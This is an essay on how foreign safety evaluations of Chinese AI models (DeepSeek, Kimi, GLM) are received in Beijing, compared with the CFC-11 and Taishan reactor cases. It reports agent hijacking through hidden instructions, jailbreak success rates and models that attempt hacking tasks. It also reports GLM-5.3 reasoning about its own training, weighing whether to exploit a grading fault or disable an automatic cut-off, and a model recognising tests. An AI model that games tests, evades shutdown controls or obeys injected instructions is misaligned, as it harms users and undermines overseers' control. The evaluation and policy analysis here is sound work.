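On 30 September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies.

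Two of the results are plainly about safety. One concerns *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than those running on leading American models. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The other result is that, with a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

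Chinese officials had good reason to care about the hijacking result, since Chinese companies also build agents on DeepSeek's models. But it appeared on the same page as claims that the models cost more to use than a comparable American one, did worse than the best American model on almost every benchmark, and repeated Communist Party narratives. The page also included a warning about how quickly people were downloading the models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, introduced the work as a comparison of American and "adversary AI" and concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

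The press also mixed the security findings with other material. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) listed the cost comparison, the hijacking result and the political answers together. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, put the hacking in the headline but also repeated Lutnick's warning.

It is unclear whether CAISI told DeepSeek or Beijing about its evaluation before publishing it, and whether any Chinese official responded. The closest official statement came six months before the evaluation, after Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had banned DeepSeek from its employees' government devices. CGTN's *China opposes U.S. government's ban on DeepSeek* (2025) reports that Mao Ning of the Foreign Ministry objected to stretching the concept of national security and to politicising trade and technology,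 and promised to protect the rights of Chinese companies. In that account, she did not address whether DeepSeek's products were secure. Her reply made sense for a ban but would be a poor answer to CAISI's 94% figure. An official could still easily reuse it, because the figure came from the same department as the ban.

### CAISI's later evaluations

CAISI's next two reports on Chinese models focused heavily on how their capabilities compared with those of other models. According to its summary of the first, Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI's 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro used nine benchmarks in five fields, all measuring capability. On a set of hard hacking puzzles, for example, the model scored 32% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

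The July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 contains much more about safety, some of it favourable. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried against the model succeeded. GLM-5.2 also refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. It answered sensitive biological questions less often than the other Chinese models, though much more often than the American ones.

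CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 as an agent, giving it ten tasks that required it to develop working attacks on software step by step. It refused none of them. The model seems to recognise requests that sound criminal but not technical work that a criminal might want done.

The better hijacking result may not be a response to the 2025 evaluation, because Z.ai is a different company from DeepSeek and developers everywhere have been working on hijacking. CAISI mentions no contact with Z.ai, and the company had published no results of its own on hijacking or safeguards.

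CAISI's joint test of Kimi K3 with UK AISI had the narrowest focus, which was how well the model could hack. The institutes tested it on a simulated company network where a full attack takes 32 steps, about 20 hours' work for a human expert. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes noted that the simulation was easier than real life because it had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path deliberately built in by its designers.

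An official in Beijing could have learned from that report that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and that it could sometimes break into a small, badly defended network on its own once it had initial access. The report also gave the official a reason to do nothing, because Kimi K3 was well behind models American companies already sold. It is unknown whether the report prompted Moonshot's later curbs on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

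### Three findings on GLM-5.3 and one surprise

GLM-5.3 is the best case for studying how Chinese authorities receive foreign findings, because several testers examined it within weeks and Z.ai had already said publicly that the model was dangerous enough to delay. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters in August that Z.ai said it had added protections by screening risky requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to reject malicious tasks while still helping with legitimate security testing.

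On 17 September, CAISI published an assessment that ranked GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model with the strongest hacking skills. Twelve days later, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic reported the bypass rates of 64% to 100% described earlier, and that the same techniques had failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. GLM-5.3 also refused none of the 13 attack scenarios in Irregular's test, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*.

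It is unclear whether Z.ai replied to any of the three. It might repeat the argument from its August announcement that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not only to the customers of a few closed companies. Fasano and colleagues accept part of this argument, writing that the model's abilities can also help defenders. The dispute is mostly about the safeguards, and Z.ai would need its own measurements to respond on that point.

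On 15 October, Apollo Research reported a surprising finding. In transcripts of routine tests that did not mention training, Højmark and Newman came across GLM-5.3 reasoning about its own training, which they call *update-aware reasoning*. VnExpress' *AI Trung Quốc có thể 'giả vờ ngoan' để qua mặt* (2026) reports that in one test, GLM-5.3 did not exploit a fault that let a model pass without the right answer, reasoning that a wrong answer might harm its successors. In another test, it considered disabling an automatic cut-off to finish its task, then concluded that this would set a bad precedent for later systems.

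The model behaved well both times. Højmark and Newman think it was protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted, but they warn that the same reasoning could lead it to protect bad goals.

Apollo also tested five other open models for the behaviour, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and two American models, Google's Gemma 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. VnExpress, citing Tech Times, reports that Apollo found nothing similar in about 8,000 runs but considered the sample too small for a firm conclusion.

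Højmark and Newman guess that the reasoning grew out of reinforcement learning, as the model learned to think about how its trainers would score it. Only Z.ai can check this guess, because only it has the records of the training runs. They urge any developer who finds such reasoning during training to disclose it. It is unclear whether they told Z.ai before publishing, or whether the company has searched its records or answered them. The *South China Morning Post* in Hong Kong did cover the finding, and VnExpress took much of its account from that coverage.

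### The accusation of 8 September

Beijing responded quickly to a different kind of claim. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models. Lim and Kok report that the agencies also thought the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". Beijing called the accusation "groundless".

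The Chinese government had a clear reason to answer the accusation, though it often appears not to respond to scores. The agencies had accused it of knowing about wrongdoing, so silence could have looked like an admission. A jailbreak rate is not an accusation against anyone in government, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson would need a briefing from an engineer before answering a question about one.

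A charge of distillation is also harder to check than a benchmark score. A Chinese laboratory can rerun a public benchmark by itself, but a Chinese investigator checking for distillation would need the American companies' records of who sent which questions, and probably the Chinese companies' training data. Neither side is likely to hand these over. An official can therefore call the charge groundless at little risk, but a Chinese laboratory could embarrass an official who dismissed an accurate score as groundless.

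Distillation can spread safety flaws between models. Højmark points out in VnExpress that other developers could distil GLM-5.3 and pass its update-aware reasoning on to their own models. This concern applies equally to an American company that trains on Chinese output, so a tester could raise it without mentioning theft.

### What happens when the claims arrive together

A safety result is less persuasive when it appears alongside claims about theft, rank or market share, for several reasons that have little to do with whether the result is true.

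The first person in Beijing to read a foreign report may be a diplomat or trade official, who will respond to the part they understand. A spokesperson knows how to answer a boast like Lutnick's statement that American AI "dominates," and the 94% figure may then go undiscussed even though no one has disputed it.

Ranking models also makes a safety warning less clear. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI described DeepSeek's models as far behind and also as a risk to American national security. Both can be true, because a mediocre model with no defences can still leak a company's passwords, but a hurried reader will wonder why anyone should fear a model that CAISI calls inferior. UK AISI put very similar measurements to better use by treating the gap between open and closed models as time for defenders to prepare, which readers can act on regardless of who is ahead.

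Rapid growth in a model's use is relevant to safety because more people are exposed to its flaws. NIST reported in its 2025 summary that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, but it put the figure under a headline about the rise of Chinese models, where it reads as a complaint about competition. The figure would have strengthened the warning if NIST had put it next to the hijacking result, as an estimate of how many agents might be vulnerable.

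None of this has to be deliberate. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI is responsible for studying the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, the adoption of foreign AI, the state of competition and possible security vulnerabilities, so one team collects all of it and publishes it together. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared nine days after the accusation of 8 September and three days before the talks in New York. It would have been understandable, though perhaps wrong, for a Chinese official to see that sequence as a campaign.

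### Are the Chinese objections right?

Officials, developers and scholars in China could raise three serious objections to foreign tests. Each is partly right, and it helps to check them against the evaluations.

The developer can object that the testers never spoke to it and may have set the model up badly, but this objection is weak for tests of ability, at least for GLM-5.2. CAISI used Z.ai's recommended settings and the compressed version of the model that Z.ai seems to serve to customers. It also used a special prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests; without it, the scores would have been 5–10% lower. CAISI also reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores.

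The same objection is stronger for tests of safeguards. CAISI ran the American models with their developers' extra filters and GLM-5.2 without any. This was sensible, because anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets it without filters, but it means that part of the gap comes from the filters. An American open-weight model would be a fairer comparison. CAISI included one, gpt-oss, in its 2025 comparison, but NIST's summary gives only a combined jailbreak figure for the American models. A separate figure for gpt-oss would have shown whether the objection was right.

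CAISI also seems to have worked with American developers in a way it did not with Z.ai. When it measured hacking ability, it used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with the outer filters switched off, which presumably required the companies' help. This made the comparison of abilities fairer to everyone, and it suggests that CAISI can work with a developer when both want to.

The second objection, which Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has raised, is that Washington alone sets the criteria.

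She has a strong case on political answers. CAISI counted it against DeepSeek when its models echoed narratives that CAISI considered false and favourable to the party, so a developer could fail the American test by complying with China's own filing standard. More careful measurement won't settle this disagreement about what a model should say. NIST's summary also gives no underlying rates for its finding that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many such narratives as American ones, so a reader can't tell whether such answers were common.

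The objection mostly fails for tests of hacking ability. ExploitBench, developed by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, awards points for concrete steps such as crashing a browser engine or taking control of it, and whether an attack works doesn't depend on the political system. UK AISI ran its own tests on GLM-5.2 and placed it level with Opus 4.6 on narrow hacking tasks, as CAISI had. Britain is an American ally, so this won't persuade everyone. But China's own AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 lists the spread of hacking ability as a risk, so the Chinese and American governments already agree that it is worth measuring.

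Cai also demands reciprocity, and the evaluations meet about half of that demand. CAISI tests American models on the same benchmarks and publishes their scores, including the ones that show they are better at hacking. But there is no way for results to travel in the other direction, from China to the United States. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which describes CAISI under its new name, calls it the point of contact for industry and gives it no duty to receive findings from foreign testers. A Chinese laboratory that found something alarming in an American model would have much the same trouble reporting it as a foreign tester has reporting findings to China.

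Officials most often make the third objection, that security is an excuse for trade restrictions. CAISI's institutional role supports their suspicion. The Commerce Department, which controls exports, also runs CAISI, and one of CAISI's listed tasks is to help ensure American "dominance" of international standards. Lutnick drew a commercial conclusion from the DeepSeek results on the day they appeared.

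In June 2026, nearly nine months after the critical evaluation, the US government delayed putting DeepSeek and more than 100 other firms on a trade blacklist, according to OECD's *US Delays Blacklisting Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek Despite Security Risks* (2026). It had considered the step because of alleged support for China's military and attempts to obtain American technology, not because of jailbreaks. The bad score therefore did not lead directly to a sanction. The favourable results for GLM-5.2 also count against the suspicion, because a body that only wanted evidence against Chinese models would have had little reason to report that no public attack could hijack one.

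The objection explains why a Chinese official might distrust a finding, but it doesn't make the finding wrong. For example, foreign evaluators found that DeepSeek was vulnerable to jailbreaks. When DeepSeek hired Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, to assess a later model, Concordia also found that adaptive jailbreaks sharply reduced the model's safety scores.

### What would make a finding more credible

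A finding should be easier to believe if a Chinese laboratory can repeat it, if non-Chinese models were assessed the same way, if the developer heard about it first, and if someone in China has confirmed it. The published findings vary in how well they meet these conditions.

| Finding | Method | Models compared | What a sceptical reader in Beijing would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST on DeepSeek, 2025 | Public and private tests | Four American models | Cost, downloads, political answers and Lutnick's remarks |
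| CAISI on GLM-5.2 | Public and private tests | American and Chinese models | Z.ai's revenue and market value in the introduction |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Public and private tests | GLM-5.2 and leading American models | Little besides hacking |
| Fasano and colleagues on GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's own simulated tests | Claude models | The tester sells the model that came out better |
| Pogorelec on Irregular's test of GLM-5.3 | Irregular's own framework | Closed models tested earlier | The tester sells AI security |
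| Højmark and Newman on GLM-5.3 | Reading transcripts of standard tests | Five other open models | The model behaved well in the examples |

A public test can be repeated, but developers can also train on it, on purpose or by accident. Irregular encountered a similar problem when it asked GLM-5.3 to find security holes that the testers had planted in open-source code. Code that the model had memorised played a part in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, and the model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when told not to. Some closed models also use memorised code in this way, so the problem isn't unique to Chinese models. As a result, a high score can overstate how well a model would do on unfamiliar software.

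The best approach is to use both public and private tests. CAISI found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on a private programming test that CAISI had built, although Z.ai had placed the model above Opus 4.7 on coding. If a Chinese laboratory got the same scores as CAISI on the public tests, it would have some reason to trust CAISI's results on the private ones.

A repeat test may not reproduce the original score exactly. CAISI's July assessment gives GLM-5.2 about 21% on ExploitBench, and the joint report with the British two weeks later gives it 24%. Small differences in set-up can move a score by that much. A sender should say in advance how close a repeat result must be to confirm the finding. Otherwise, a three-point gap can become an excuse to dismiss the whole finding.

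Comparing Chinese models with foreign ones protects the tester from the charge of singling out China. It also helps answer a regulator's first question, whether holding back a Chinese model would make any difference. Apollo therefore made a good choice in including two American open models. Neo Research, a testing laboratory in Singapore, would be a useful partner for the same work. VnExpress reports that in June Neo Research found a related trait in Kimi K2.6, which showed signs of recognising when it was being tested.

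Notifying developers privately would be less of a burden than testers may think. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July (CAISI, 2026), but the published version quotes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so there were at least nine days in which CAISI could have sent Z.ai a draft. The weights had been public since June, so a short delay for comments would have put nobody in extra danger. Z.ai might have pointed out a mistake or supplied results from its own filtered service. If Z.ai hadn't replied, CAISI could have reported that it had asked for comments, which would have answered the complaint about testing without the developer's knowledge.

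Notifying the developer before the weights are released is far more useful, because the developer can still act on the finding, as DeepSeek did when Wiz contacted it, but it is harder to arrange. A tester with only four days has to choose between giving the developer all four days and telling the public in time. The best compromise is probably to message the developer privately on the first day and publish on the last.

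Confirmation by a Chinese laboratory matters most. The Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT could present the result to officials as a Chinese measurement, so an official who acted on it would not seem to be obeying Washington. The foreign tester would have to accept that the laboratory might get a lower score, publish nothing, or take the credit. Those terms are worth accepting for testers who mainly want the model fixed.

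These four conditions are inferred from the objections and from officials' replies to other claims. No published finding about a Chinese model has clearly met all four, so nobody yet knows whether meeting them would be enough.

### What the sender isn't free to send

Some obstacles are on the sender's side, and for a government the most obvious is secrecy. The executive order of June 2026 provides for classified testing of advanced models. NIST gives CAISI the lead on "unclassified evaluations" and has it coordinate with the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which leaves the classified work to others. If a classified test revealed something frightening in a Chinese model, the people who knew couldn't tell Z.ai or CNCERT/CC until someone with authority declassified it. The most serious findings are the most likely to be held up this way. It is unclear whether any Chinese model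 has gone through such a test.

CAISI published three more reports on Chinese models after the reported instruction in June to pause public evaluations, so the instruction either covered something narrower or didn't last. As of 24 November, NIST's publication list showed no evaluation of a Chinese model after the one of GLM-5.3. That two-month gap is weak evidence that the evaluations have stopped, because CAISI left a longer one between its reports on Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. But a Chinese laboratory that plans its work around American reports can't be sure there will be another.

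Private American testers generally need a licence to send software or technology covered by export rules to organisations on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's blacklist. The list includes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and, since January 2025, Zhipu, now called Z.ai. The rules leave out most material that is already public, so a published score, a paper or a link to ExploitBench is usually safe to send. An unpublished test suite might need a licence even if nothing in it is dangerous.

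Oddly, a careful tester who keeps the method private until the developer has seen it takes a greater legal risk than one who publishes everything first, whose risk is almost none. American rules on hacking tools exempt technology shared to disclose a vulnerability, but it isn't clear that reporting that a model is good at hacking counts as disclosing one. The rules are stricter for biology, because they control some unpublished technology for producing dangerous pathogens. A tester whose evidence includes a laboratory protocol would be wise to consult a lawyer before contacting anyone in Beijing.

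A British or Singaporean institute has more freedom with tests it wrote itself, though it would have to check its own country's rules. The institute could also send the work to an institution that isn't on the list. An American company that wants a Chinese replication might do best to publish its method and let a foreign institute make the introduction.

The last limit is that the evidence may help an attacker. How much to withhold depends on whether the model's weights have been released. Before release, a working jailbreak or a transcript of a successful attack gives criminals something they don't have. After release, users can remove a downloaded model's safeguards anyway, so withholding an attack's exact wording mainly protects the developer's hosted service and other models with the same weakness. Finished attack code and biological instructions are dangerous in either case.

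Testers can often describe a test well enough for someone else to rebuild it. CAISI keeps its 30 malicious hacking requests private, but it says publicly that they cover planning attacks, developing exploits, sabotage and evading common defences. It also says that each request states a clearly malicious purpose, and that CAISI scores how much relevant detail the model gives. A team in Shanghai could write 30 new requests from that description and run them on the same GLM-5.2 weights. If the model refused most of those too, the two sides would have confirmed a result without exchanging any dangerous requests.

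## What happened when foreigners warned China of dangers in other fields

Two foreign warnings about technical dangers in China outside AI are documented well enough to trace from warning to outcome. In 2018 scientists reported that somebody was making a banned gas that destroys the ozone layer, and much of it turned out to come from eastern China. In 2021 a French company warned of trouble at a Chinese nuclear plant it had helped to build. In both cases Chinese officials publicly rejected the most serious claims and the problem later shrank, but it is less clear how much the warnings contributed.

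### A gas that should have been disappearing

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam expand. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries agreed to stop producing it by 2010. Old foam and cooling equipment still leak the gas, so scientists expected emissions to fall slowly as those stocks ran down.

*An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that after 2012 the amount of CFC-11 in the air fell only about half as fast as before. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown by half, which suggested a northern source. In Hawaii, CFC-11 had started to rise and fall together with other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. Montzka and his colleagues estimated that emissions had increased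 by 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, though changes in the upper atmosphere might explain up to half of that. They thought secret production was a more likely cause than leaks from demolished buildings.

The paper appeared on 16 May 2018 and did not accuse any country. To find the factories, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, contacted 25 Chinese foam manufacturers and suppliers through online trading sites. Of the 21 that replied, 18 admitted using CFC-11, according to Caixin's *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence* (2019). They said it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternatives. EIA's Avipsa Mahapatra told Caixin that by June the group had a list of companies producing the gas, and that it gave the list to the Chinese government first. EIA published its report in July, just before the treaty's members met in Vienna.

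### Vienna, July 2018

The Montreal Protocol has a secretariat, standing panels of experts and regular meetings, so there was an established place to discuss the scientists' finding. *Earth Negotiations Bulletin's Summary report, 9–14 July 2018 (2018)* records that the European Union asked to put CFC-11 on the agenda and that China supported the request. The head of the secretariat, Tina Birmpili, urged delegates to use the institutions they had created. The treaty's scientific panel told them that emissions at the new level would delay the ozone layer's recovery by nine years. Japan added some financial pressure by saying it might struggle to keep paying into the treaty's fund for developing countries if some of them were still making the gas. That fund had helped pay for China's phase-out.

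China's delegate replied on the last day that inspectors had visited sites and taken samples, that their preliminary findings did not support EIA's claims, and that China would not tolerate accusations based on "weak data". But he praised the treaty's expert panels and encouraged them to collect more evidence.

Inspectors destroyed two illegal CFC-11 factories that same month. One was behind a seafood workshop in Liaoning province and the other was in an idle plant in Henan, where they found 29.9 tonnes of the gas, according to the Government of China's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019). Officials had also checked 19 foam companies, of which 12 were clean, one had CFC-11 and six were still under investigation, according to a letter from the Chinese embassy in London summarised in EIA's *Illegal CFC-11 production*. Someone judging China's response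 by the speech in Vienna alone would not have known about these actions.

In November the treaty's members adopted Decision XXX/3, which asked the expert panels for reports. It also asked governments to send any useful data by 1 March 2019 and told them all to enforce the ban. The decision did not name China, which probably made it easier for Beijing to accept.

### Inspections, and another denial

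Between August and October 2018, the Chinese environment ministry inspected 1,172 companies. It found CFC-11 in raw materials at ten of them and fined six a total of 1.4 million yuan, an average of about $34,000 each.

Officials cited the small number of violations as evidence that the problem was small. In May 2019, *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues) used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace the gas to its sources. Four separate computer models produced similar estimates. Eastern China had emitted about 7,000 (±3,000) tonnes more per year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That was 40% to 60% of the global increase, and most of it came from Shandong and Hebei provinces.

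A centre at the environment ministry replied that significant use of CFC-11 in China was "impossible", because sales of legal foaming agents matched the foam industry's output (Hou (2019), in *'Impossible' that large amounts of ozone-harming CFC-11 used*). Chinese experts had a reasonable argument for this, which Caixin explains. About a tenth of the gas escapes early on, so 7,000 tonnes of emissions would mean that companies were using about 70,000 tonnes a year, more than the whole national quota for the main legal alternative. But local inspectors had already caught one Shandong company that made 1,102 tonnes in less than a year, and about 64 factories of that size could have produced the 70,000 tonnes.

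Two of the scientists who doubted the estimate in Caixin's article, Yao Bo and Hu Jianxin, later worked on the treaty panel's review, Yao as an author and Hu as an adviser. The review (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021, in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*) attributes a large part of the global increase to eastern China and concludes that new production caused the rise there. This is perhaps the most encouraging detail in the case, because the panel gave Chinese sceptics a part in checking the evidence and the report supported the foreign finding.

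By then the ministry had also found a better way to enforce the ban. Underground factories are easy to hide, but they need carbon tetrachloride, which only 16 Chinese plants produced as a by-product. From June 2019 the ministry stationed inspectors at all 16 in two-week shifts and required the plants to install automatic meters. Ten chemical companies set up a hotline and paid informants up to 500,000 yuan. The ministry also planned its own air-monitoring network, due to start in 2022.

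### Did the warning cause the fall?

Emissions did fall. The table shows the estimates from NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers* (2021), in thousands of tonnes a year.

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (to 2018 for the world) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The warning may have had less effect than the order of events suggests, because illegal production of CFC-11 had probably begun to decline before anyone published a warning. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce some CFC-12 along with it. Chipperfield and his co-authors report that eastern China's emissions of CFC-12 dropped suddenly in about 2016 and its emissions of carbon tetrachloride in about 2017.

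Something other than the warning may have started the decline, possibly China's general campaign against pollution, since workers at a Hebei foam factory told EIA that they hid their materials when they heard central government inspectors were coming. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) gives the warning only tentative credit, saying that "perhaps" timely reporting and Chinese action avoided a long delay to the ozone layer's recovery. The warning probably sped up a decline that had already begun, and the controls on carbon tetrachloride made it harder for production to recover.

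### The Taishan reactor

The Taishan nuclear plant in Guangdong province, about 130 kilometres west of Hong Kong, has two large reactors. The French company Framatome designed them and helps to maintain them (Quartz's *Chinese owner of Taishan nuclear plant disputes safety concerns*). Framatome's parent company, the French utility EDF, owns 30% of the plant (South China Morning Post's *China's Taishan nuclear plant 'operating safely', French firm says*). The majority owner is the state company China General Nuclear (CGN).

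Framatome sent its most alarming message to Washington. CGN was on the American trade blacklist, so Framatome needed permission to use American technology to help with a leak of radioactive gases from the fuel. It contacted the US Department of Energy in late May 2021, applied formally on 3 June, and sent a memo on 8 June asking for a faster decision. In the memo it described an "imminent radiological threat to the site and to the public", according to Nuclear Engineering International. American rules make it easier to approve such help in an emergency, so Framatome had a reason to use strong language.

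CNN obtained the correspondence and published the story on 14 June. In the letters, Framatome also accused China's safety authority of raising the permitted radiation limits outside the plant to avoid a shutdown (WTOP's *US assessing reported leak at Chinese nuclear power facility* (2021)). Framatome was much calmer in public, describing a "performance issue" and saying the plant was within its safety limits. EDF confirmed that gases had built up in the cooling circuit of reactor 1 (Roxburgh (2021)). The next day, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman said radiation around the plant was normal (Hong Kong Free Press' *China says no abnormality in radiation levels around nuclear plant* (2021)).

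On 16 June the Chinese nuclear regulator gave a more useful answer. It denied that radiation had leaked into the environment and that it had raised the radiation limits outside the plant, but confirmed that about five of the reactor's more than 60,000 fuel rods had damaged casings. Gases had escaped from the rods into the sealed cooling-water circuit. It was therefore accurate to say that the fuel had leaked but, on the available evidence, wrong to say that the plant as a whole had.

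EDF said on 22 July that it would have shut down a reactor in that condition in France, but that the decision belonged to the plant's operator. On 30 July CGN announced that it was stopping reactor 1 to find the cause and replace the damaged fuel. The reactor restarted in August 2022.

The operator already knew about the fuel problem before the warning. EDF had known of the gas build-up since October 2020, and the measurements came from the plant itself. CGN would eventually have had to stop the reactor for refuelling, and it could have replaced the rods then. But it had kept the reactor running for months despite the problem, and it shut the reactor down less than seven weeks after CNN's report. The publicity and EDF's statement probably brought the shutdown forward. Private talks between French and Chinese engineers might have had the same result a little later, and nobody outside the companies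 can separate the effect of those talks from that of the public pressure.

### Comparing the two cases

| | CFC-11 | Taishan |
|---|---|---|
| Independent measurement | Two global networks and stations downwind of China | None inside the reactor |
| Treaty or contract | A production ban that China had accepted | Part-ownership and a maintenance role |
| Named Chinese authority | The environment ministry | The nuclear regulator, part of the same ministry |
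| Publicity | A leading journal, newspapers and a campaign report | CNN, then newspapers worldwide |
| Cost of compliance | Low, since legal substitutes existed | High, with a large reactor idle for about a year |

If foreign pressure did help at Taishan, then a warning can work without independent measurement and even when acting on it is expensive. Two cases can't show that the other three features, which both share, are the ones that matter. Both cases ended in action, and a warning that officials quietly ignored would be much less likely to leave such a full record. The same ministry also handled both, and it may be more responsive than others.

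The treaty doesn't guarantee compliance either. In its *Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025), the Environmental Investigation Agency points to record concentrations of HFC-23, another controlled gas, and asks whether the treaty's institutions are good enough to enforce it.

### Which conditions hold for AI models

AI compares best on independent measurement, at least for hacking. Rigby's team had to work out what factories were doing from traces of gas that reached South Korea and Japan. A tester can download GLM-5.3 and run the same test on the next model, much as NOAA kept measuring the air. What happens inside a company is more like Taishan, because outsiders can't see Z.ai's training records unless the company cooperates.

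An official can more easily put off dealing with an AI model's score on a hacking test than with the ozone measurements, because the 7,000 tonnes had already been released into the air, in breach of a rule.

Foreign testers mostly have no treaty or contract to rely on. No treaty bans companies from publishing dangerous models, so a foreign government can't point to a ban that Beijing has accepted. The closest equivalent is the set of voluntary commitments that Z.ai signed in Seoul. A contract is more realistic than a treaty. DeepSeek hired Concordia AI to assess one of its models, and a foreign tester with a similar agreement would be in something like Framatome's position, with access to the people who run the system and a recognised reason to complain. The developer could still ignore the complaint, as EDF's deference to the operator at Taishan shows.

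AI has no equivalent of the environment ministry either. EIA knew which part of the Chinese government was responsible for regulating CFC-11, and journalists knew whom to question.

Publicity is easy to get, but in both older cases the first response was a denial. That shouldn't discourage testers much, since the first illegal CFC-11 factories were demolished in the same month as the speech about weak data. EIA's sequence is worth copying. It gave the government the names privately, waited a few weeks, and published just before a meeting at which China would have to comment. Testers can do this for a model already in circulation, but not when they have only four days before a release.

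The comparison with CFC-11 is weakest on the economic cost of acting on a warning. The gas came from small illegal workshops that nobody in Beijing wanted to defend, and their customers could buy a legal substitute. Z.ai and Moonshot are prominent companies doing something lawful that the government generally encourages. Briefly delaying a model's release would still cost little, certainly compared with leaving a reactor idle for a year. A permanent ban on publishing the model's weights would cost the developer far more, and officials would want much stronger evidence before imposing one.

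Timing matters more for AI than it did for CFC-11. NOAA estimates that by 2019 foam and other products in eastern China held about 75,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013, and the gas will keep leaking out for years. Collecting all that foam was impractical, so the ministry controlled the raw material. The comparable time to act on an open-weight model is before the developer publishes the weights.
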